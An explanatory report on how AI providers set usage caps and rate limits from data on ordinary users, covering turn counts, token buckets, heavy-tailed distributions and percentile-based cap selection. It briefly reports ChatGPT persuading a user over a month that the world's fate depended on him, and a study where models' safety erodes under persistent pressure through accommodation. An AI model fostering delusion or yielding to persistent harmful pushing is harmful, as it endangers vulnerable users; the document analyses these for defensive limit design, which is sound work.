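# Setting limits on AI use from the behavior of ordinary users

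## What usage limits are and what they are meant to stop

Companies that run AI models limit how much any one customer may use them. A person chatting with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude may run out of messages until the next week, and a business whose software sends requests to the same models may get an error if it sends too many in one minute. One of several reasons for these limits is to make abuse harder. Providers often set them by looking at how much ordinary customers use the models. If almost no legitimate user needs more than some amount, a limit just above that amount will inconvenience almost nobody. It is harder to know whether the limit will also stop people who mean harm, because data on ordinary customers contain nothing about abusers.

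### Turns, tokens and the kinds of limit

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behavior in AI, defines a turn in a chat as one user message and the reply that follows it. A session is usually one continuous conversation, though Anthropic also uses "session" for a five-hour period of use. "Turn" has a different meaning when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task by calling tools such as a file editor. In an example Anthropic gives developers, Claude takes four turns to fix a bug after a single user message: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, and finally reports success. Developers can cap the tool-using turns, but a cap of five limits the model's work on one request, whereas in a chat it would allow five user messages and their replies.

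Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can work with at once, including the conversation so far. On paid plans, Anthropic gives its newest models windows of up to 1 million tokens and others 500,000 or 200,000, with some of that space reserved for the reply. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude can summarize the earlier messages and continue if the user has turned on its ability to run code. The window limits a conversation's length, but this doesn't translate into a fixed number of turns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* explains that a few long exchanges can take up more room than many short ones.

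A cap is a fixed maximum on turns, length or amount of use, after which the service stops or slows the user. A rate limit is a cap on requests or tokens per unit of time. Rate limits matter most on the API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers' software, rather than a person typing, sends requests to a model. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organization in the lowest of three standard tiers may currently send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens per minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens per minute. Whichever limit the customer reaches first applies. In an example from OpenAI, 20 tiny requests use up an allowance of 20 requests per minute even though most of a 150,000-token allowance remains.

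Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket (these "tokens" are not units of text). The bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, each request uses some of its contents, and the service refuses requests when too little remains. Capacity therefore returns continuously, not all at once at the start of each minute. A limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one per second, so a short burst can trigger an error even if the customer would have stayed under 60 for the whole minute. OpenAI also limits how fast traffic may grow. It advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A faster increase can cause an error even when the customer is within every other limit.

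Allowances over days, weeks or months are more familiar to people who use the apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* gives a Premium seat 50 messages per week to the company's most powerful "Pro" models and a Standard seat 15 per month. OpenAI (2026) gives ChatGPT Plus subscribers up to three hours of voice conversation a day. Some limits are set in money, such as the $500 of API use per month on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. Talkdesk's *AI Agent Platform*, which businesses use to build customer-service bots, has an optional limit on the length of each customer message. The limit is 500 characters by default and 3,000 at most, and the business chooses whether the software trims or blocks anything longer. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a 2023 notice to early users of the Bing chatbot, set a maximum of five turns per session.

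### Why volume matters for harm

Some kinds of misuse are hardly worth attempting without thousands of requests, though others take only one. To copy a model, for instance, someone collects its answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Spammers and fraudsters need to send a great many messages because they expect most to fail. OpenAI therefore advises developers who build products on its API to be careful about offering bulk processing or automated social media posting. It also advises them to limit what each user can do per day, week or month, with either a hard stop or a human review for users who exceed the limit.

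As a rough calculation, suppose someone wants 100,000 answers. At 50 messages per week, one account would need 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. At Anthropic's API limits for Opus 5.5, the same job takes 25 minutes if the answers average 100 tokens, and a little over four hours if they average 1,000, because the output limit then becomes the tighter one. The API limits leave room for large legitimate businesses, and therefore for large abusers too. All these limits apply per account or organization, so an actor who controls many of them can regain much of the lost speed.

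Long conversations are a separate worry. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In an extreme case that was already public by then, ChatGPT had persuaded Allan Brooks, over nearly a month, that the fate of the world was in his hands. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of transcripts from the case.

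OpenAI has since reported, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), that updates improved the rate of safe responses in long conversations by 50% in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in tests about harm to others. The company built these tests to be difficult. It did not publish the starting rates, so it is hard to say how large the remaining problem is.

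It is also unclear whether length itself does the damage. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that pursued one fixed harmful objective through long conversations and measured safety along the way. Models that were safe on the first turn were not reliably safe later. The study attributes the decline to sustained persistence and not to the number of turns alone. It suggests that this may happen because models attend unevenly to long texts and because they tend to accommodate a user's position, so that an early concession affects later replies. If that is right, a cap on turns cuts persistence short, but it also stops a novelist on the eightieth turn of an edit who isn't pushing the model toward anything. A cap also does little about risks that build up across separate conversations, which OpenAI now tries to handle with short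 safety notes that carry over from one chat to the next.

### One cap, three purposes

Google says the rate limits on its Gemini models are for fair usage, protection against abuse and system performance. Fair usage and performance are mostly about sharing scarce computing power. Limits are also meant to keep the model reliable. Microsoft gave this reason for the Bing cap, since very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. There is evidence for a general problem of this kind. *EUDAIMONIA* cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that performance on a task drops by 39% on average when the instructions arrive over several turns.

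One cap can serve all three purposes, or its purpose can change from one to another. Microsoft had raised the Bing limit to 30 turns by September 2023. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft said that nobody reached the limit and that it had become "more of a bot throttling mechanism", according to Search Engine Roundtable.

The purpose of a cap determines how it should be designed, starting with what it counts. If the aim is to share computing power, the provider should count something close to computing power. Messages are a poor measure because tasks differ so much in size. OpenAI estimates that a Standard business seat covers between 5 and 45 messages to its GPT-6 Astra model in five hours. Google's Gemini app used to count prompts, and a mid-priced plan allowed up to 100 a day to one of its models. In May 2026 Google began counting computing use instead, based on the complexity of the prompt,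 the features in use and the length of the chat.

A capacity cap can also work as intended while stopping many honest users. They have used their share, and the provider will sell them more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that reaching an allowance does not by itself mean the company has restricted a user's account. An abuse cap that stopped as many honest users would be a bad one, and selling exemptions from it would be odd unless payment and a track record count as evidence of good faith. Anthropic seems to take roughly that view. It may start new organizations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and it raises those limits automatically as the customer builds up a history.

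Whether a new chat should reset the count depends on the limit's purpose. When users hit a reliability cap, the provider wants them to open a new chat because the model starts fresh. If a new chat also reset an abuse cap, users could easily evade it, so that count has to follow the account or organization across conversations. OpenAI has separated these purposes in its free service. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to what the free version includes, free users could send unlimited text messages from the week of August 10, 2026. OpenAI still makes those chats subject to "abuse-prevention safeguards".

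### Unusual use and abusive use

Before imposing a cap meant to stop abuse, a provider can estimate how many ordinary users it would interrupt. To do this, the provider measures some behavior, such as messages per day, among users it believes to be legitimate. The resulting distribution, called a benign baseline, shows how many of those users would exceed any given cap.

The weak point is that "unusual" and "abusive" are different properties. Whether a behavior is unusual depends on how many other people do the same. Whether it is abusive depends on what the person is trying to do, and on what comes of it. The two can combine in four ways:

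| | Legitimate | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A student asks six questions about an essay | A swindler asks for one persuasive letter to one victim |
| **Unusual** | A company has a model summarize 40,000 old documents overnight | A script collects answers all night to train a copy of the model |

A cap on volume restricts heavy users whether or not they mean harm, because a company with a legitimate need and someone trying to copy the model may send similar numbers of requests and tokens. More detailed tests can also confuse legitimate and harmful use. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access when signs of suspicious activity pass certain thresholds, and that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A volume cap can't stop a swindler who sends only a few requests. OpenAI notes that a request can look ordinary on its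 own but mean something different alongside earlier signs of harmful intent.

Allan Brooks does not fit the table very well. His use was extremely unusual, but he was not abusing anything, and the person at risk was Brooks himself. A limit on conversation length might have helped by protecting him from an unreliable model. A provider that treated him as a suspect would have misread the situation.

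A small example illustrates the terms people use to judge a limit. Suppose a service has 1,000 legitimate accounts and 10 abusive ones, and it flags every account that sends more than 200 messages in a day. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive, is 10 out of 1,010, or about 1%. On a given day, 20 legitimate accounts and 6 abusive ones send more than 200 messages. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that the limit catches, is 2%. This puts 200 messages at roughly the 98th percentile of legitimate use, meaning that about 98% of legitimate accounts send that many or fewer. The detection rate, the share of abusive accounts caught, is 60%. The precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 6 out of 26, or about 23%.

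These figures are for accounts on one day. Different legitimate users may exceed the limit on different days, so the share who exceed it at least once in a year could be much higher than 2%.

The service could have calculated the 2% false positive rate in advance from a log of legitimate accounts alone, and could have done the same for any other cap. The 60% detection rate depends on how the abusers behave, so the service could not have calculated it that way. If all ten abusers had kept to 150 messages a day, the detection rate would have been zero and the false positive rate would still have been 2%.

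## How people ordinarily use chatbots and coding agents

Companies keep most of their logs of ordinary use private, so outsiders rely on conversations that people published or donated, a few studies of paid volunteers, and the totals that companies release. In nearly all of this material, the typical conversation is short, often a single turn, but a few run to hundreds or thousands of messages.

### Turns per conversation

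*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations with five chatbots, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Users had made the conversations public through share links, which the researchers found in the Internet Archive. The study compares them with WildChat, an older collection of 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for letting researchers keep the logs.

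In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) reanalyzed 98,007 English-language conversations from the two collections, excluding those with Claude. They counted only answers that the user followed with another message, so a five-turn conversation contributes four answers and a one-turn conversation is excluded.

| | Turns, mean | Turns, median | Answers with a follow-up, mean | Answers with a follow-up, median |
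|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shared links | 5.28 | 2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Gemini, shared links | 4.92 | 1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Claude, shared links | 4.49 | 2 | not included | not included |
| Grok, shared links | 3.69 | 1 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Perplexity, shared links | 1.41 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, WildChat | 1.61 | 1 | 3.3 | 2 |

Most of the difference between the two halves of the table comes from whether one-turn conversations are included. At least half of the shared Gemini conversations ended after one turn. Those that went further averaged about 12 turns (11.2 answers that got a follow-up, plus the final answer). The left half is the relevant one for estimating how many conversations a cap would stop, because a cap applies to everyone.

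Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, paid 1,058 people to bring everyday tasks to one of 20 models. Their 2,155 conversations had a median of eight messages (reported as "turns"), four from the user and four replies. WildChat's median, counted the same way, is two messages. Participants had ten minutes per task and wrote down their thoughts as they went, so the setup probably affected the conversation lengths a lot.

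Role-play and companionship produce much longer conversations. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) collected 25,940 conversations that enthusiasts donated from Character.AI, a site where users talk with invented characters. The median conversation had 10 turns and the mean was 40.41, with a standard deviation of 145. The longest had 11,491 turns. Each turn also seems to be a single message, since the collection has roughly 1.05 million messages, or about 40 per conversation.

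*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Of the 531,044 conversations measured on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The Chai and PIPPA data are now too old for setting limits from their exact values. The overall distribution of conversation lengths in the Chai data is still useful because it comes from a platform's own records rather than from volunteers.

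The data on coding agents are newer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published logs of their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex, covering 43 developers and 4,265 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. Developers made a median of one request per session, with a mean of 9.2, a 90th percentile of 18 and a 99th percentile of 137. The agents made a median of 25 tool calls per session, with a 99th percentile of 1,438.

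*SWE-chat* (2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who opted in to logging. Its totals work out to about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session, not far from the TraceLab means of 9.2 and 101. The two groups were chosen differently, so the similarity is somewhat reassuring, at least for the averages.

### Messages per person

Many caps apply to an account over a day or a week, and there is less public data on use over those periods. OpenAI reported about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, figures restated in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about 26 messages per user per week, or fewer than four a day. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) compares this with weekly averages of 34 messages at Virginia Tech and about 49 at Cedarville University. These averages don't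 show how many people send ten times as many messages.

A few sources give some idea of how much use varies between people. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), a worker at the 95th percentile sends six times as many messages as the median worker. For coding messages alone, the ratio is 17. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) found a smaller gap among users of a tool that searches health records. The busiest fifth had a median of 5.0 tasks per active day, against 2.0 for everyone else. About 12% of that busiest fifth used the tool on only one day, so someone who does many tasks per active day can still use it very little over a month.

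*Collective Voice* (2025), a small trial of two chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, shows how much one person's use can differ from that of others. Participants had a median of 3 exchanges a day with one of the bots and a mean of 4.98, but the highest count for one person in a single day was 101.

API traffic is even more uneven. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released logs in *A Year in LLM Serving* from a platform that runs models for other people's software. The logs cover 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users between April 2025 and April 2026. This averages 53 requests per user per day, but most users sent relatively few requests and a small number sent a great many. In a workload that *ServeGen* (2025) examined, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests.

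None of these sources gives the full distribution of messages per person per day on a large consumer chatbot, which an outsider would need to check whether a daily cap is generous.

### Length in tokens

The length of user messages varies at least as much as the number of turns. In the shared conversations that Yan and colleagues studied, user messages averaged 135 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,821, presumably because some people paste in whole documents. Platform averages ranged from 33 tokens on Perplexity to 185 on Gemini.

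Requests through an API are longer, partly because software often sends earlier conversation or background material with each new question. In the logs of Nixon and colleagues, inputs mostly ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, and the totals imply an average of about 5,800 tokens of input and 400 of output. Inputs from coding agents are even longer. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the median model call carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and only 875 tokens of newly processed text. Counting everything toward a length limit would therefore make the measured input more than 100 times as large as counting only the new text.

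### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The tail in the Chai figures thins out slowly. 1.2% of conversations run past 500 messages and 0.1% run past 5,000, so a tenfold increase in length cuts the share of conversations by a factor of 12.

Suppose the share of conversations longer than *x* messages is proportional to *x*⁻ᵏ. Multiplying *x* by 10 divides the share by 10ᵏ, which must equal 12, so *k* = log₁₀ 12, or about 1.08. Each doubling of the length cuts the share by a little more than half.

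If users dropped out at a constant rate, with half of the remaining conversations ending every ten messages, fewer than one in a quadrillion conversations (one half to the 50th power) would run longer than 500 messages. On Chai, about one in 83 did.

Irvine and colleagues give a different slope, −1.8, but it measures something else. Their slope describes how many conversations have each particular length, whereas −1.08 describes the share above a length. To get from the first to the second, one adds up everything from *x* upward:

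∫ₓ^∞ *t*^(−*a*) d*t* = *x*^(−(*a*−1)) / (*a*−1), for *a* > 1

Adding up the distribution above a given length makes the slope shallower by one, so a slope of −1.8 for the distribution itself corresponds to −0.8 for the share above that length. The −0.8 is the figure to compare with −1.08. If it held exactly, the share would fall by a factor of only 6.3 between 500 and 5,000 messages, leaving about 0.19% above 5,000 instead of 0.1%.

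Rounding could explain part of the gap, since "0.1%" might stand for anything up to 0.15%. The paper also presents its line as an illustration, not a fitted estimate. Forecasting from my best reading of the two points would be risky, since two points can't show whether the tail departs from a straight line.

The slope also determines whether an average is meaningful. On an ideal curve of this kind, the variance is infinite when the distribution's own slope is −3 or shallower, and the mean is also infinite at −2 or shallower. Irvine and colleagues attribute the problem to the variance, but a sample average still converges, slowly, as long as the true mean is finite. The mean is infinite at a slope of −1.8, but finite at −2.08, the slope that the two Chai figures imply for the distribution itself. Real conversations can't be infinitely long, but their average depends heavily on how many very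 long ones are in the sample, so the Chai researchers averaged only over conversations of at most 100 messages.

### Means, standard deviations and percentiles

Roughly calculated from rounded figures, the longest 1.2% of Chai conversations held at least twice as many messages as the shorter half put together. Conversations in the shorter half had at most 10 messages each, so they add at most 5 to the average number of messages per conversation. The 1.1% with between 500 and 5,000 messages add at least 5.5, and the 0.1% with more than 5,000 add at least another 5.

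Standard deviations are even more sensitive to extreme values, because they square each distance from the mean. In PIPPA, one conversation of 11,491 messages accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Removing it from the 25,940 conversations would lower the standard deviation from 145 to about 126. The mean would fall by less than half a message, and the median would not change.

A common way to define "abnormal" is anything above the mean plus three standard deviations, which for PIPPA is about 475 messages per conversation. If conversation lengths followed a bell curve, about 0.13% would be above that cutoff. On Chai, a broadly similar service, 1.2% of conversations were longer than 500 messages, about nine times that share.

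Another textbook rule, this one for removing outliers, does worse. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) analyzed 87,957 early ChatGPT conversations with a median of 6 messages and a mean of 16.48. To make a chart clearer, the researchers removed conversations that lay outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times its width. This removed 8,412 conversations, almost 10%, compared with the roughly 0.7% of cases the rule removes on a bell curve. That is harmless in a chart, but an alarm based on the same rule would go off for nearly one conversation in ten.

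Percentiles avoid these problems because they depend only on rank. If PIPPA's longest conversation had run to 100,000 messages, the dataset's 99th percentile would be the same. But estimating high percentiles requires enough data near the top. Of the 2,155 conversations in Jin and colleagues' data, only about 21 lie above the 99th percentile and two above the 99.9th, so an estimate of the 99.9th would be close to a guess.

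### Why there is no single ordinary user

A percentile still has to be calculated for a particular group, and groups differ greatly in how they use AI. On Perplexity, which works much like a search engine, 63% of requests were for information and the median conversation was one turn. The makers of a companionship app want users to keep talking. A developer may type one instruction and leave an agent to make 25 tool calls.

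Pooling these groups hides how a limit affects the smaller ones. Suppose that 5% of a service's conversations are companionship chats with the same lengths as Chai's, and that no other conversation passes 500 messages. A cap at 500 would stop only 0.06% of all conversations, which looks harmless, but it would stop 1.2% of the companionship chats. That is 20 times the pooled rate, because 95% of the pooled conversations are of other kinds, which the cap wouldn't stop.

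Splitting the data by product helps only partly, because people use one product for different things. In OpenAI's enterprise data, the 95th percentile was 8 times the median for creative media and 17 times the median for coding, within the same service. A provider could also split by task, but each split leaves fewer conversations for estimating the tail.

### What the data count

The definition of "turn" can change a result by a factor of two, as the ThoughtTrace and PIPPA figures show. Someone who read PIPPA's median as ten user messages would think that role-players write twice as many messages as they do.

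Conversations are also an unreliable unit of measurement, because the user decides when to start a new one. Deng and colleagues suspected that their longest cases, with more than 700 messages, came from people who never opened a new chat when they changed the subject. Two people who otherwise use a chatbot in the same way can differ greatly in the number and length of their conversations if only one of them starts a new chat for each subject.

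Counts of use in different units differ more with agents. In Zhu and colleagues' data, each developer request led to almost nine model calls on average. The unit also matters when comparing firms. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that firms at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms. It attributes only 36% of that gap to the number of messages and most of it to heavier work per message.

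An account isn't necessarily a person, either. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the heaviest accounts in their data may be automated applications, or proxies and routers that pass on requests from elsewhere. One such account might serve thousands of light users. Some people also hold several accounts, which makes one heavy user look like several moderate ones in the log.

### Who is in the data

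The way researchers collect conversations can affect their results as much as which chatbot people used. ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 turns in the shared-link data and 1.61 in WildChat. Some of the difference may come from the interface and the dates, but people also tend to share conversations they think are worth showing to someone, which leaves out most one-line questions.

The coding data have their own selection biases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 14,789 sessions from chat histories found in public code repositories with 5,785 from developers who had opted in to logging. Such a sample mostly leaves out work on private company code, which might look quite different. The TraceLab sessions come from the researchers' own work, and with only 43 developers, a few people with unusual habits could shift the upper percentiles.

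No one has established that all these users were legitimate, either. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged user messages as toxic in 6.8% of the shared conversations, and a second classifier did so in 9.7%. Toxic language isn't the same as abuse of the service, and many abusers are polite, but a collection that includes such material clearly hasn't been restricted to blameless use. Gosling and Dale say they did not check the donated logs exhaustively.

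The longest Chai conversations have more than 5,000 messages. Sending that many in one day would mean sending one every 17 seconds around the clock, so either the counts include earlier days or some of those users were not people typing. A provider would base a cap on the heaviest users' behavior, so any abusers or scripts among them could skew it.

### Limits already in force

Existing caps also shape the data. Chai's distribution has a spike at 70 messages because users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and some of them used all 70 in one conversation. The spike doesn't measure how long those people wanted to talk, since some may have been about to stop and others might have gone on to 700.

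The spike also understates the limit's effect, because a free user who split the 70 messages between two characters would appear as two shorter conversations, neither of which shows that the user hit the limit. Time limits are less visible. The ten-minute limit per task in ThoughtTrace cut off long conversations without producing a spike at any particular length.

If Chai had calculated the 99th percentile of daily messages from its free accounts, the result could not have exceeded 70, because those accounts were capped at 70 messages a day. The company could then have concluded that 70 was enough for practically everyone, even if people wanted to write more. Data from paying users would avoid the cap, but those users are probably keener than free users. A cleaner method is to lift the limit for a random sample of free accounts and count the messages they send.

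## Choosing a cap from a percentile of ordinary use

A provider can turn a log of ordinary use into a cap by sorting and counting its entries. This method guarantees only that the cap will, on average, stop no more than a share of future legitimate cases that the provider chose in advance.

### From a log to a cap

The provider first decides what counts as one case. A case should be whatever the cap acts on, so a conversation if the cap ends conversations, or one account's use over a day if the cap is daily. Small choices in this definition can change the result a lot. If people open an app on one day in five and the provider also counts the days without use, a cap that stops 1% of account-days will stop people on 5% of the days when they use the app.

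Next, the provider collects *n* cases that it believes to be legitimate, preferably from users whom no existing cap was holding back. It then picks α, the false positive rate it will tolerate, such as 1% of conversations. Finally it sorts the cases from smallest to largest and sets the cap at the *k*-th smallest, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 5,000 conversations and an α of 1%, the formula gives 5,001 × 0.99 = 4,950.99, so *k* is 4,951. If the 4,951st shortest conversation had 180 messages, the service allows 180 messages and refuses the 181st.

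The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next conversation, which isn't in the log yet. If it comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of *n* + 1 positions in the sorted list, from below the shortest to above the longest. Since *n* + 1 − *k* of those positions are above the cap, the chance of exceeding it is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is never more than α. Ties are common because many conversations have only one or two messages, but they can only lower this chance. Statisticians use the same rule in conformal prediction, a way of attaching guarantees to forecasts. The rule doesn't assume a bell curve or any other shape, which helps because chatbot conversation lengths have heavy tails.

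### How much data the rule needs

A cap at the 99.9th percentile (α = 0.1%) needs at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, *k* is 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the cap is the largest value in the log. With 998, the formula gives 998.001, which rounds up to 999, but the log has only 998 values. In general, the provider needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 99 for a rate of 1% and 9,999 for a rate of 0.01%.

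Using more than the minimum of 999 cases is safer because the guarantee holds on average over all the samples the provider might have drawn, and any one sample can be unrepresentative. When the cap is the largest of 999 values, there is about a 13.5% chance (0.998⁹⁹⁹) that all 999 fall below the 99.8th percentile, which puts the true false positive rate above 0.2%, twice the target. With 99,999 cases, the cap is the 100th largest value, and the true rate will usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

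A heavy tail makes the cap even less stable than the error rate. Suppose that, as in the Chai data, the share of cases longer than a given length falls by a factor of 12 for each tenfold increase in that length, and that many providers each draw 999 cases from this population. After excluding the highest and lowest tenth of their caps, the largest remaining cap would be about 17 times the smallest. With 99,999 cases each, it would be about 1.3 times the smallest.

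These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. A log of 999 conversations from 40 people holds much less information than one from 999 people, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

### How small rates add up

A cap that stops only 1% of conversations can still stop most regular users at some point, because they have many conversations. If each conversation has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the cap, a user has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of hitting it at least once in 100 conversations. A cap at the 99.9th percentile lowers that to 9.5%. To get it down to 1%, the provider would need a rate of about 0.01% per conversation, and therefore a log of roughly 10,000 cases or more.

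Users have more chances to exceed a cap when it covers a shorter interval. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a business whose software runs around the clock has a 76% chance of exceeding a per-minute cap set at the 99.9th percentile at least once a day. This calculation again assumes independence, which is unrealistic for minutes because busy minutes cluster together.

It is a poor assumption for conversations too, because their length depends a lot on what someone uses the chatbot for and on habits such as never opening a new chat. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, and 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations exceed the cap. If the long conversations fall at random, about 634 users hit the cap, most of them once or twice. If they all belong to 50 people who write interactive fiction, only those 50 hit the cap, about 20 times each.

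The false positive rate per conversation is 1% in both cases, so a provider that looks only at that rate can't tell them apart. I think the second case is often worse, even though it affects far fewer people, because a user who loses one chat in a hundred may barely notice, while a novelist who loses one in five will probably leave.

For users with 100 conversations each, differences between people can only lower the 63% figure. A person who hits the cap in a fraction *p* of conversations avoids it in all 100 with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Because this function is convex, its average over people with different values of *p* is higher than its value at the average *p*. More people therefore never hit the cap, and fewer people account for all the stops.

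In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 legitimate accounts, a cap of 200 messages stopped 2% of them on a given day. Over a year, the share stopped at least once would be 2% if the same accounts exceeded the cap every day, but more than 99.9% if every account had an independent 2% chance of exceeding it each day. One day's log isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

A provider can avoid the problem by applying the percentile rule to each user's longest conversation in a month. Then α is the share of users who hit the cap at least once in a month, and the provider doesn't have to assume anything about whether one person's conversations are independent. But the cap will be higher, and a 99.9th-percentile cap requires 999 users instead of 999 conversations. In the fiction example, a rate of 1% per user would mean raising the cap until only 10 of the 50 writers reached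 it.

### Several caps at once

Most services require users to stay under several caps at once. If each of five caps stops 1% of cases, together they stop between 1% (if the same cases exceed all five) and 5% (if no case exceeds more than one). If the caps are independent, they stop 4.9%.

A provider can safely divide α by the number of caps. To stay within 1% overall, each of the five would get a rate of 0.2%, which requires at least 499 cases. Dividing this way is too cautious when the caps overlap, as caps on requests and on tokens usually do. A more accurate method is to replay the log with every cap switched on, count the cases that at least one cap stops, and adjust the caps based on that count. Because the caps may apply over different periods, the provider has to count in a common unit, such as accounts per month.

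### What the percentile leaves out

Choosing a cap this way controls only how often the provider stops people who did nothing wrong. To weigh that error against letting abuse through, the provider needs more than a log of ordinary use.

Let *N* be the number of cases and *C* the cost of one error, with *b* for benign users and *a* for abusive ones. *F*(*c*) is the share of cases at or below a cap *c*. The cap wrongly stops a share 1 − *F*_b(*c*) of the benign cases and misses a share *F*_a(*c*) of the abusive ones, so the total cost is

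*L*(*c*) = *N*_b·*C*_b·(1 − *F*_b(*c*)) + *N*_a·*C*_a·*F*_a(*c*)

Raising the cap slightly spares the benign users who were just above it, which saves *N*_b·*C*_b·*f*_b(*c*). It also lets through the abusers who were just above it, which costs *N*_a·*C*_a·*f*_a(*c*). Here *f* is the density, or how thickly cases are packed around *c*. At the best cap the two amounts are equal:

*f*_a(*c*) / *f*_b(*c*) = *N*_b·*C*_b / (*N*_a·*C*_a)

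The left side measures how much more typical the count *c* is of abusers than of ordinary users, and the right side compares what is at stake for each group. A log of benign use gives *f*_b and a fair estimate of *N*_b. The provider has to find or guess the other four quantities, so the benign distribution alone cannot determine the best cap.

Two hypothetical services each have 1,000,000 legitimate accounts and 1,000 abusive ones on a given day, and their legitimate users behave identically. On both, the share of legitimate accounts that send more than *c* messages is 100/*c*² (for *c* of 10 or more), so 1% send more than 100. The abusers' daily counts are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. Wrongly stopping a legitimate user costs $1. Missing an abuser costs $25 on the first service, where abusers post spam, and $200 on the second, where they run scams.

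In both cases *f*_b is 200/*c*³ and *f*_a is 1/1,000, so *f*_a/*f*_b is *c*³/200,000. The right side of the condition is 40 for the spam service, which gives a best cap of 200 messages, and 5 for the scam service, which gives a best cap of 100.

| Cap, messages per day | Legitimate accounts stopped | Total cost, spam service | Total cost, scam service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (99th percentile) | 10,000 | $12,500 | $30,000 |
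| 200 (99.75th percentile) | 2,500 | $7,500 | $42,500 |
| 316 (99.9th percentile) | 1,000 | $8,900 | $64,200 |

A provider that used the 99th percentile everywhere would choose the right cap for the scam service by luck and pay $5,000 a day too much on the spam service. Using the 99.9th percentile everywhere would be much worse for the scam service.

The condition can also give the wrong cap, because it only finds places where a small change doesn't help. Suppose the spammers' counts are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The condition then gives a cap of 93, with a total cost of about $34,800, but the best choice is to have no cap, which costs $25,000. The provider therefore has to compare the condition's solution with the extremes.

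The percentile rule is still useful because providers rarely know how many abusers they have or how those abusers behave, so any calculated optimum would rest on guesses. If the ratio *f*_a/*f*_b keeps rising with the count, the Neyman–Pearson lemma also implies that no other test based on that count catches more abusers than a cap does at the same false positive rate. This fails if abusers cluster in the middle of the range, for instance because their scripts all send 60 messages.

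Rough guesses about costs may be good enough. In the example, the best cap varies with the cube root of the cost ratio, so the eightfold difference in that ratio between the two services only halves the cap. The cap's sensitivity would differ for other distributions, but a provider can easily try a few cost estimates and see whether the cap changes much.

The formula also simplifies by counting each abuser as either stopped or missed, since someone who hits a cap of 200 messages has already sent 200.

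### Bursts and steady use

A cap on requests per minute has to work for customers who send requests steadily and customers who send them in bursts. The token bucket, which Anthropic uses for its API, does this with a capacity of *B* credits and a refill rate of *r* credits per minute. If each request uses one credit, *B* is the largest burst the service will accept and *r* is the steady rate. Credits beyond *B* are lost, so a customer can't save a quiet week's credits for a larger burst.

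Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, tested a bucket with a capacity (*B*) of 100 credits and a refill rate (*r*) of 80 per minute. If a customer sends 150 requests at once to a full bucket, the service accepts 100 and refuses 50. The bucket needs 37.5 seconds to gain enough credits for those 50, and an empty bucket takes 75 seconds to fill. In any *t* minutes, the service accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests, which is 180 in one minute, 500 in five minutes and 4,900 in an hour.

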